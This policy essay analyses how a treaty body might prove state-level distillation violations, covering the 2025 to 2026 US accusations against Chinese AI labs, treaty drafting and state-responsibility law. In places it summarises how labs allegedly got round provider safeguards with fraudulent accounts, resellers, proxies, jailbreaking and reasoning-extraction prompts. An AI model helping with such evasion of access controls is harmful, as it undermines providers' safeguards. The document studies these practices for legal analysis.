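# Standards of Proof for Distillation Allegations Between States

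## The accusations of 2025 and 2026 and what distillation is

Distillation is the training of one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models without objection, but distilling another developer's models is disputed. In January 2025 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models, and by September 2026 three US government agencies had made a similar charge against six Chinese companies. The Chinese government rejects the charge and describes distillation as a normal technique that American companies use too.

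No treaty in force prohibits distillation, though older agreements on intellectual property may cover some of the conduct around it. A treaty dispute over distillation is therefore hypothetical. It would require a future agreement in which states promise that their companies will not distil foreign models, and a treaty body, which the agreement empowers to decide whether a state has complied. The people who weigh the evidence for that body are its assessors, and each fact the accuser has to prove is an element of the violation.

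The burden of proof determines which party loses if a fact is not established. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the assessors treat a fact as established. Suppose the accusing state bears the burden, and the assessors think it 70% probable that a company distilled a foreign model. The accuser has proved that fact if the standard is "more likely than not", but not if it is "beyond reasonable doubt".

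The accusations mostly concern companies, while a treaty binds states. Source identification is the technical question of whether accounts or traffic can be tied to a particular laboratory. State attribution is the legal question of whether that laboratory's conduct counts as the state's own. An accuser can identify the laboratory and still fail to show that the state is legally responsible for what it did.

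### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants a small model, the student, to solve school arithmetic problems. The developer writes 5,000 problems and sends each one to a stronger model, the teacher. One problem is to find the average speed of a train that covers 180 kilometres in two and a half hours. The teacher responds that speed is distance divided by time, that 180 divided by 2.5 is 72, and that the train therefore averages 72 kilometres an hour. Each request and its response form one exchange. The developer saves all 5,000 exchanges and trains the student on them.

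A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Suppose the teacher follows "180 divided by 2.5 is" with "72", and the student at first gives "72" a probability of 0.05. The training software measures the error, usually as the negative logarithm of that probability, which here is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. It then slightly adjusts the student's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the error. When the student gives "72" a probability of 0.6, the error has fallen to about 0.5. The software repeats this for every token of every saved response, until the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

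A model's reasoning is more useful to a distiller than its answers, because a student model that sees the steps can learn a method and use it on other problems, instead of having to work one out from the answer alone. Distillers therefore look for reasoning as well as answers. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, set out its own accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which describes prompts that asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a response it had already completed.

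Developers can also use the teacher to grade the student. Suppose the student attempts the train problem four times. The developer sends the attempts to the teacher with a rubric, a list of what earns marks, and the teacher gives two of them nine out of ten and the other two a one. Reinforcement learning, a form of training that works through rewards, then makes the student more likely to produce attempts like the two good ones. A teacher used this way is a reward model. The student trains on its own writing rather than the teacher's, but the teacher's grades are still outputs, so this too is distillation. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude in this way.

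Distillation predates the language models in dispute. Google researchers developed what they called knowledge distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner (2026), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In the 2015 method, a student model learned from all the probabilities a teacher model assigned to the possible answers. For one photograph, these might be 0.90 for "dog", 0.09 for "wolf" and almost nothing for "car". An outside customer of a language model usually receives only text, so distillation between companies has come to mean, in Toner's description, prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another.

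Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip parts of the training process. Toner is explicit that this falls short of stealing a model, which means obtaining the file of its parameters, probably several terabytes for a leading system. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says distillation has its main effect in post-training, the stage that refines a model for particular tasks after the much more expensive pretraining has built its basic abilities.

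How much distillation has helped Chinese developers is disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have closed the gap, in a story NDTV carried as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, and described it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner's view is closer to theirs. She told the senators that there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation, and that it surely helped somewhat but was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor. The dispute matters less for a treaty than it might seem, since a ban could apply whether or not the distillation helped.

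### Ordinary practice and illicit use

The accusers accept that distillation is legitimate in general. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that leading laboratories distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Toner gives the example of Google's Gemini Flash models, which Google distils from larger Gemini models. She adds that academics commonly distil commercial models in their research, and that the industry largely tolerates this as long as they don't build commercial competitors.

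Chinese researchers have done so openly. For the story that NDTV carried, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. In one of the papers, from November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, and assembling 10,750 bilingual examples. The team used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models on it.

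Providers, the companies that run the teacher models, set limits on distillation in their terms of service. OpenAI restricts the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic restricts the training of competing systems without its permission. Whether a use is allowed therefore depends heavily on its purpose. Two customers can send identical requests and save the same 5,000 answers, one to study how the model reasons and the other to train a rival product. The Shanghai paper shows that these limits can be awkward to apply, since academics did the work but the model they improved belongs to a competitor of OpenAI.

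Anthropic also objects to how Chinese laboratories get access to Claude. It does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, citing national security. Anthropic says that laboratories get around this by using resellers, which pass many customers' requests to a provider through their own accounts. It calls those accounts fraudulent. When Anthropic describes a campaign as illicit, it is objecting to both the competitive purpose and the disguised access.

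Distillation "is not illegal", according to Reuters, and Toner classes the breach of a provider's terms as a contractual violation. She allows that recreating a competitor's training data through distillation could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means, but she presents this only as a possible legal theory. A contract binds the customer who accepted it, and the customer's government is not a party, so even a proven breach of OpenAI's terms would show a treaty body only that a company broke a private contract.

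Chinese developers are also unsure of the boundary. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that developers had in recent months asked China's industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of output for training begins. The government publicly encourages distillation for industrial applications, in guidance that eight agencies issued in January 2026 as part of a manufacturing policy package. According to Reuters, the government documents do not instruct companies to distil American models.

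### From company complaints to a committee finding, 2025

OpenAI and its partner Microsoft raised concerns soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, but accounts differ on how firmly they did so. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours stronger measures against China, says that both companies claimed DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on ChatGPT. A Bloomberg report printed in Taipei Times (2026) says that OpenAI began raising concerns privately and opened a probe with Microsoft into whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation. Bloomberg's wording is the safer description of the companies' position that month, because opening a probe is weaker than making a claim. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, went further, telling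 Fox News in 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

The first formal finding came from Congress, when the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked* on 16 April 2025. The third of the report's four findings about the company was that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used "unlawful model distillation techniques" to create its model. According to SiliconANGLE's *China's DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025), the committee also accused DeepSeek of training on data "unlawfully obtained" from American AI companies.

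Assessors would have trouble with both halves of that finding. "Highly likely" sounds like a standard of proof, but the committee could choose its own threshold and attached no number to it. "Unlawful" implies that a law was broken, but the finding does not name one.

Shortly after DeepSeek released an updated R1 in June 2025, some other developers claimed that it had also drawn on Google's Gemini models, according to FDD.

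### The companies publish, February 2026

In a memo to the House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on what OpenAI and other American laboratories had developed, and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting round its defences. Taipei Times reports two of the alleged methods: accounts that OpenAI associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that masked where the requests came from, and networks of unauthorised resellers had helped others evade its controls. OpenAI also described distillation as largely tied to China and occasionally to Russia.

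Anthropic followed on 23 February with the most detailed accusation so far. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax, and said that together they had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The three shares were very unequal:

| Accused company | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic says the company was after |
|---|---|---|
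| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by AI agents, tool use |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents' reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, rewording of politically sensitive answers |

DeepSeek, the company at the centre of the public argument, accounts for about 1% of the total, so a treaty with a numerical threshold could cover MiniMax but not DeepSeek. The count is a poor measure of how much each student model gained, since a few thousand well-chosen pieces of reasoning may teach a model more than a million routine ones. Anthropic said that it had traced each campaign to its laboratory with "high confidence", a phrase that, like the committee's, has no fixed value.

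### Governments take up the charge, April to July 2026

In April, both houses of Congress heard testimony on distillation. Yusuf Mahmood wrote in testimony for the House committee's 16 April hearing that Chinese AI companies and "state-backed operatives" were using increasingly aggressive methods, and he listed distillation among the ways of attacking American AI. Toner warned the Senate six days later that clamping down on distillation would probably also affect legitimate customers.

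The White House then issued a memo. New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026) reported on 24 April that the memo attributed industrial-scale campaigns to foreign entities, primarily based in China, that used proxy accounts and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). The administration said it would share intelligence with American companies and work out best practices with them.

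The State Department took the complaint abroad in a cable to its diplomats. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that the cable asked them to raise with their foreign counterparts "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation of U.S. A.I. models", and that it mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had accused in February. The government may have confirmed Anthropic's account or only repeated it, and assessors would need to know which before counting the cable and Anthropic's accusations as separate evidence. The Chinese embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights."

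American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu, China, in July 2026. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some collection of output from leading American models could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard development technique and said it was open to acting where the conduct did constitute such theft, but made no concrete commitments. Neither the Commerce Department nor China's Cyberspace Administration responded to Reuters' requests for comment, so the Chinese answer is known only through an American source. If the account is accurate, the two governments agreed that some conduct would be wrong but disagreed about whether this conduct was, and a treaty negotiation would have to start from roughly that position.

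On 27 July, AFP reported that the Chinese government was making a similar accusation against American companies, in a story published by Deccan Chronicle as *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). A treaty body would have to expect cases from both sides, and rules of proof that favour the accuser would favour China when China brought the case.

### The joint advisory and China's reply, September 2026

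On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, issued a joint advisory with the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies". WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice from the American water industry's security network, gives the advisory's number as AA26-251A. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), they accused the six of extracting billions of tokens from exchanges with American models since 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The claim about government awareness moves the accusation a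 step from source identification towards state attribution, though knowing of a company's conduct falls well short of directing it. The agencies too acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique, as Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* records.

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the next day. Its spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times. The spokesperson said that distillation was a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and that calling it an attack was a double standard. The spokesperson added that China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese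 AI companies on this pretext. The exchange came ahead of planned talks between the two governments (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

The spokesperson's reply combines two defences. Calling the accusations "groundless" disputes the facts, while saying they "lacked legal basis" disputes that any rule forbids the alleged conduct. The legal defence is strong at present because no treaty bans distillation. A state that had signed a ban would have to dispute the facts instead.

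Companies continued to make accusations alongside the official one. VOA reports that Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted further distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. VOA also reports that OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to access its protected reasoning and linked some of that activity to individuals connected with Moonshot.

### Shenzhen and after

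President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met for the third time that year on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Before the meeting, Reuters had described distillation as a source of friction between the two countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that their earlier meetings, in Beijing in May and Washington in September, had produced an agreement to improve communication on AI-related risks. It listed AI chips and export controls among the big disputes still open. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

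The United States was meanwhile tightening its controls on computing power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on the day of the meeting covers certain overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies with headquarters in China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expected the new chip curbs to test the détente. Distillation could weaken these curbs, because a developer that can draw on an American model's answers needs less computing power to reach a given level. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) treats the chip curbs and the distillation crackdown as a combined pressure on Chinese developers. It reports that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it lost all overseas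 computing access.

Moonshot also denied that distillation was responsible for the improvements in its Kimi K3 model, telling Chinese media that they came from changes to the model's architecture. VOA repeated the denial on 3 December 2026. This answer is more useful to an assessor than the ministry's because it offers a rival explanation that someone with access to Moonshot's training records could check. But it does not rule out distillation, since a company could owe its gains to a new architecture and still have trained on Claude's outputs.

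## What a finding of violation would have to establish

A treaty body decides whether a state broke a particular rule, so what an accuser has to prove depends on the rule's wording. Negotiators who wanted to restrict distillation could write a ban, a duty to declare it or a duty to prevent it, and the same evidence could prove a violation of one but not of another.

### Three possible clauses

A ban might read, "No Party shall train AI models on the outputs of another Party's providers without authorisation", where a Party is a state that has joined the treaty. "Authorisation" is the hardest term to apply. If it means compliance with a provider's terms of service, a private company could change what a foreign state has promised by editing those terms. Authorisation also depends on which model is distilled. The September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies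 Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot AI distilled. OpenAI lets anyone download that model's parameters under a licence that allows commercial use, so training on its outputs would be hard to call unauthorised. Negotiators could avoid depending on private contracts by defining the prohibited access in the treaty itself, for instance as access under a false identity or after the provider has refused service.

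A ban on "extraction" would be ambiguous. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, uses "model extraction" for attacks in which an outsider works out a model's hidden details, such as its architecture, by using it. The guide treats distillation separately, describing it as a well-known practice that many providers nevertheless prohibit. The US agencies use "extract" more loosely, for both collecting tokens and acquiring a model's abilities. A state accused of extraction could therefore reply that saving a model's answers and training on them is not extraction. If the treaty defined extraction as collecting outputs, the accuser would no longer have to prove that anyone trained on them, but the ban would also cover a researcher who saves thousands of answers to study how a model reasons.

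A duty to declare would leave distillation lawful. It might read: "Each Party shall declare any outputs of foreign models that developers in its jurisdiction use in training." A violation would then be a missing or false declaration, however the developer obtained the outputs. A laboratory that bought a set of Claude's answers from a reseller would have to declare it just as if it had collected them itself. But models generated much of the text now on the public web, so a developer that trains on web pages trains on some of ChatGPT's answers without choosing to. Negotiators would probably limit the duty to outputs that a developer knowingly collected or bought. The accuser would then also have to prove that the developer acted knowingly.

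A duty to prevent might read: "Each Party shall take reasonable measures to prevent companies in its jurisdiction from distilling foreign models without authorisation." A state violates this clause through its own inaction. Without the words "reasonable measures", one company's misconduct would put its state in violation however hard the government had tried to stop it.

### What published drafts and verification studies cover

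Researchers who have drafted or studied AI treaties have concentrated on computing power. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) examine ten ways of detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how a state could show that its chips are not being used in a large training run. One option it considers is limiting the speed of the connections between chips, which would let them run models but not train large ones.

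Such measures would miss much of what happens in distillation. The teacher model answers queries in ordinary use, on the provider's chips, often in the accusing state's territory. Only the student model's training takes place under the accused state's jurisdiction, and that training run can be small.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the closest thing to a usable text. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and sets out a full agreement that the United States and China would lead. The draft has no clause on distillation, but it requires states to report any training run above 10²² FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform) before the run begins. The report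 must include all the training code and data, which inspectors may examine under supervision. A developer that trained on Claude's answers would therefore have to show them to the inspectors, though it would not have to label them as Claude's. Runs above 10²² FLOP may also use only approved techniques, and data generation counts as a technique. The agreement's technical body could presumably exclude distillation by leaving it off the approved list.

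A developer may train without any oversight below 10²² FLOP, and much distillation would fall under that threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University team that trained on o1's answers used Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, so each token takes about 4.3 × 10¹¹ operations. A developer could train a model of that size on about 23 billion tokens before reaching the threshold. If the team's 10,750 examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a thousandth of the threshold. Even one pass through the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax would stay below it, if they averaged 1,000 tokens and the student were the same size. Longer exchanges, repeated passes or a larger student could push the total over the threshold, as could mixing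 the answers into a large pretraining run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, ranging from security features inside chips to whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Together these could check rules on the models, data and code in large-scale AI work, which the study defines as the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. According to a footnote on scope, a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data could be verified, but a rule about all of it might not be, because a developer could break it with a small amount of computing. A ban on training with any unauthorised teacher outputs is a rule about all of the data, so negotiators would have to tolerate some undetected use or rely on evidence that doesn't come from monitoring chips.

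Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council determines whether a state has committed a violation. The Council initially has only the United States and China as members, and it decides by consensus. If that rule covers findings of violation, as it seems to, either of the two states most likely to be accused could veto the finding. A distillation treaty would need to exclude the accused state from the vote or give the decision to an independent panel.

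### The five elements

Under the ban, an accuser would have to prove that the exchanges took place, that the accused laboratory was behind them, that the outputs entered its training, that the amount or effect was large enough to count under the clause, and that the state is responsible. The other two clauses change this list:

| Element | Ban on unauthorised training | Duty to declare | Duty to prevent |
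|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges took place | Required | Useful as evidence only | Required |
| The laboratory was behind them | Required | Not required, since purchased outputs count too | Required, or at least some company in the state's jurisdiction |
| Outputs entered training | Required | Required | Required if the duty covers training and not just collection |
| Amount or effect | Required if the clause sets a threshold | Required if the clause sets a threshold | Required if the clause sets a threshold |
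| State responsibility | The company's act counts as the state's | The state's declaration was missing or false | The state knew or should have known, and did too little |

The exchanges are usually the easiest element to prove, because the provider keeps records of them. Tying them to a laboratory is harder. NSA, CISA and FBI describe aggregators that automatically hide details of the user's identity, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". An accuser might prove that a very large number of requests came through one of these services and still not know which of its customers sent them.

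An accuser would have to prove that a laboratory trained on the outputs, not just that it received them, since a laboratory has other uses for a foreign model. The agencies themselves report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. Those exchanges would appear in Anthropic's records as MiniMax traffic and might break Anthropic's rules, but using a model to write software does not train another model on its answers. The accuser would have to separate this traffic from the rest.

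A finding would also have to establish that the teacher model existed when the student was trained. The agencies say DeepSeek had distilled GPT-5, among other models, by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. A later version of R1 or V3 might have been trained on GPT-5's outputs, so the accuser would have to specify the version.

The fourth element depends almost entirely on how the clause is drafted. If the clause counts exchanges or tokens, the provider's records supply much of the proof. If it measures how much the student gained, assessors need to know how well the student would have performed without the teacher's outputs. The direct way to find out is to train the same model twice, with and without those outputs, which only the accused laboratory can do. The dispute over how much distillation has helped Chinese developers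 would matter only under a clause that measures gains, where it could decide the case.

A treaty can also presume an element of the violation, so that the accuser does not have to prove it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, assessors would not have to prove that a state was trying to build superintelligence, because the agreement presumes that aim if a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation. A distillation treaty could similarly presume that a laboratory trained on any outputs it collected under false identities, unless its state shows otherwise. The accused state would then bear the burden of proof on the element that is hardest for an outsider to prove. This would be unfair to a laboratory that had used false accounts only to compare its products with Claude, although the laboratory could open its training records to rebut the presumption.

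### Why a breach of the terms of service is not enough

Accusers often cite breaches of the terms of service, which help establish the first two elements. A provider that shows a customer registered under a false name has usually also shown that someone used an account, and perhaps who that was. Under a ban that relies on the provider's permission, the breach would also establish that the access was unauthorised.

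The agencies infer a breach of terms from the companies' use of proxies to get around geographic restrictions. That breach establishes nothing about whether the companies trained on the models' outputs, because it is complete as soon as a customer logs in. Someone in Shenzhen who uses a proxy to have Claude polish his emails breaks the same rule as a laboratory collecting a million reasoning traces.

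Providers also restrict the use of outputs to develop competing models. Proving a breach of that term requires proving that the laboratory trained on the outputs, so a provider cannot cite the breach as evidence of training without assuming the fact in dispute.

The breach doesn't establish scale either, because a customer can violate a contract with one request. It also doesn't establish anything about the state, which is not a party to the contract.

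### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

A treaty body has to make a finding against the state itself, whereas governments can punish companies without showing that a state is responsible. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July 2026 that sanctions and Entity List designations, which restrict American exports to the organisations named, would be "on the table" for firms whose distillation amounted to theft.

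International law does not normally treat what private companies do as the conduct of their state. The main statement of the exceptions is the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility (2001). The Commission is a group of legal experts that the UN General Assembly elects. Its Articles are not a treaty, but international courts regard many of them as binding custom. A distillation treaty could adopt its own rules on the subject, and if it did not, assessors would probably turn to these four:

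- Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, armies and police forces. Whatever an organ does in its official role is the state's act.
- Article 5 covers bodies that are not organs but that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that runs a prison. It applies only while the body is using that authority.
- Article 8 covers people or groups who act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the conduct.
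- Article 11 covers conduct that the state acknowledges and adopts as its own afterwards.

Article 4 would settle attribution if a ministry or a military institute did the distilling. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which concerns cyber operations carried out by AI, relies on this article. It treats whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment as separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others. A record showing that a military unit activated the system is enough to engage the state's responsibility, because the unit is an organ of the state. DeepSeek and MiniMax are companies, so an accuser of either could not rely on Article 4 in this way. Shanghai Jiao Tong University is a less obvious case because it is public, and assessors would have to establish its status under Chinese law. Even then, improving a language model's bilingual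 reasoning looks like ordinary research, not an exercise of governmental authority.

State ownership alone doesn't make a company's conduct attributable to the state under Article 5 or Article 8. The Commission's commentary treats a state-owned company as separate from the state, so the company's conduct is not the state's act unless the company is exercising governmental authority or the state uses its control to bring about that conduct.

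Under Article 11, a state is responsible for private conduct if it adopts that conduct as its own, and expressing sympathy is not enough. After Iranian students occupied the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it. The International Court of Justice held in 1980 that this made the occupation an act of the Iranian state. China's commerce ministry has done nothing comparable. It called the accusations groundless, and a government can hardly adopt conduct that it denies took place.

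### How much control is enough

Most disputes over a company would depend on Article 8, and courts have disagreed about how much control it requires. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court found that the United States had financed, trained, armed and organised the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. It held that this support, even combined with choosing the contras' targets and planning their operations, did not make their abuses acts of the United States. For that, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. The United States was still responsible for what its own officials had done, including arming and training the rebels.

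The appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser test in *Tadić* (1999). It had to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces had been fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia, which affected the charges available against a Bosnian Serb defendant. It held that "overall control" was enough for an organised armed group. A state had this control if it financed or equipped the group and also helped coordinate or plan its general military activity, even without ordering any particular act.

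In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), which concerned the massacre at Srebrenica, the International Court rejected the overall control test for state responsibility. It accepted that the test might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict was international, but thought it stretched the link between a state's conduct and its responsibility too far. To be responsible, a state had to have effective control over each operation in which the violations occurred.

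An accuser of an AI company would gain little by persuading assessors to prefer the overall control test from *Tadić*. The tribunal applied that test only to groups organised like a military. For private individuals and other groups, it required the state to have given specific instructions for the particular act or publicly approved it afterwards. A software company is closer to this category than to an army.

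Suppose that a ministry gives a laboratory subsidised chips and a deadline for matching the best American model, and the laboratory decides by itself to distil Claude. The United States gave the contras more help than this, and their abuses were still not attributed to it. Suppose instead that an official tells the laboratory to collect Claude's reasoning through a named reseller. Article 8 would then apply because of that instruction, even if the ministry had no other influence over the company. An accuser relying on attribution therefore needs specific evidence, such as an order, a contract or a funding condition that calls for distilling foreign models.

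### When failing to prevent is enough

Under a duty to prevent, an accuser doesn't have to show that the state controlled the company. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the Court did not treat the killings at Srebrenica as Serbia's acts, but it found that Serbia had violated the Genocide Convention by failing to prevent them. Serbia had strong influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and reason to know of the danger, and it had not shown that it took any step to avert it.

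The Court called the duty to prevent a duty of conduct. A state must make an effort to prevent the harm with the means reasonably available to it, but doesn't violate the duty merely because the harm happens anyway. Lawyers call this effort due diligence. The duty begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. A violation also requires the harm to have occurred, so an accuser would still have to prove the distillation.

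A state's duty of due diligence also covers the conduct of companies. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised on the duties of states that sponsor companies to mine the deep seabed. These states must "ensure" that the companies obey the rules, which the Chamber interpreted as a duty to make the best possible efforts through laws and enforcement. A state that does this is not liable for every breach by the company.

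A tribunal has already applied similar reasoning to China. In the 2016 South China Sea arbitration, the arbitrators found that China knew Chinese fishing vessels were harvesting endangered species at several reefs, and had tolerated and protected the vessels when it should have stopped them. They held that China had breached its duty to protect the marine environment. China took no part in the case and rejects the award, so it would probably resist a clause modelled on this reasoning.

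For distillation, reasonable measures might include a law against obtaining foreign models' outputs under false identities, an investigation when another state identifies a reseller, and a requirement that laboratories keep records of their training data. Baker and colleagues suggest a reporting duty as one way to tell whether a government is behind a company's violation. They reason that a host government should notice violations on its territory before an international verifier does, so its failure to report one could indicate complicity. This inference seems weaker for distillation than for a hidden data centre, because a laboratory's requests to Claude leave the country as ordinary internet traffic, which a government could easily miss.

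A treaty can make the state's knowledge easier to prove by including a notification procedure. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that suspects a violation notifies the other state, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The notice does not prove the accusation, but after receiving it the accused government could no longer plausibly say that it had no reason to look, and assessors could ask what it had done in response.

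Both governments have reasons to hesitate over such a duty. The United States would have to police American laboratories for distillation of Chinese models, which Beijing has complained about since July 2026. Both governments would have to inspect companies' training data more closely than either now seems inclined to. The accused state could also argue that the provider was better placed to prevent the conduct, since it runs the teacher model and can close accounts. I think that argument reduces what the state can reasonably be expected to do but doesn't remove the duty, because only the laboratory's own government can compel it to open its records.

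### What "awareness" would prove

The agencies make two different claims about what the Chinese government likely knew. In their summary, they write that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Under the heading "Attribution", which in cybersecurity usually means identifying the source, they write that the Chinese AI sector turned to distillation "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". The government could know that Chinese developers in general rely on distillation, which is lawful and which it encourages, without knowing that MiniMax was using thousands of fraudulent accounts.

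Neither phrase would support attribution. In *Nicaragua*, the United States knew about the contras and funded them, but that was not enough. The summary and the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot AI do not assert that the government instructed, directed or controlled the companies.

Under a duty to prevent, the government's knowledge would be one of the main facts in dispute, and the agencies' wording would address it directly. Assessors would still need to know which officials were aware of which campaign and from what date, what the government could have done, and whether it did it. They would also have to decide how much weight to give "likely" when the agencies do not publish the basis for it.

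Evidence that China supervises its technology companies closely would not be enough to show that it knew about distillation by one of them. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), which arose after mines damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court held that a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that it knew what happened there. The Court nevertheless found that Albania must have known about the mines, partly because it had kept a close watch on the strait and could have seen minelaying from its coast. An accuser of China would need comparable evidence, for instance that regulators had reviewed a particular laboratory's training data.

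### What Reuters found in the Chinese documents

The best public evidence of the Chinese government's attitude is Reuters' November 2026 review of more than 300 documents, which The Straits Times also published as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents show distillation moving from research into industry, with companies writing software to automate it and hiring specialists to prepare the training material. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers because they can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question and then reuse that answer in training.

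For the first three elements, some of the academic papers are better evidence than the advisory. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, then using those plans to help train a smaller model. The researchers themselves acknowledge that they made the exchanges and used the outputs in training. But open academic work of this kind is often small in scale, and it is probably not what negotiators would most want to prohibit. The covert campaigns that the agencies describe are allegedly enormous, but the companies have admitted nothing.

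China's January 2026 guidance encourages distillation in industry, and Shanghai and Shenzhen have promoted techniques that reduce the need for computing power. According to The Straits Times, none of the government documents instructs companies to distil American models. A factory could follow the guidance by distilling a large Chinese model into a small one. The documents therefore help China on attribution, because the accuser must show an instruction and the published policy contains none. A secret instruction could exist, but the accuser would have to prove it with other evidence.

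If a duty to prevent had been in force, the same documents would have counted against China to some extent. Chinese researchers had been publishing papers about training on OpenAI's outputs since at least November 2024, so the government should have known about the practice while it was promoting the technique. It would also have been reasonable to ask what China did after the Chengdu talks of July 2026, where American officials raised their concerns directly. None of this shows that the government knew about fraudulent accounts, which the published papers do not discuss.

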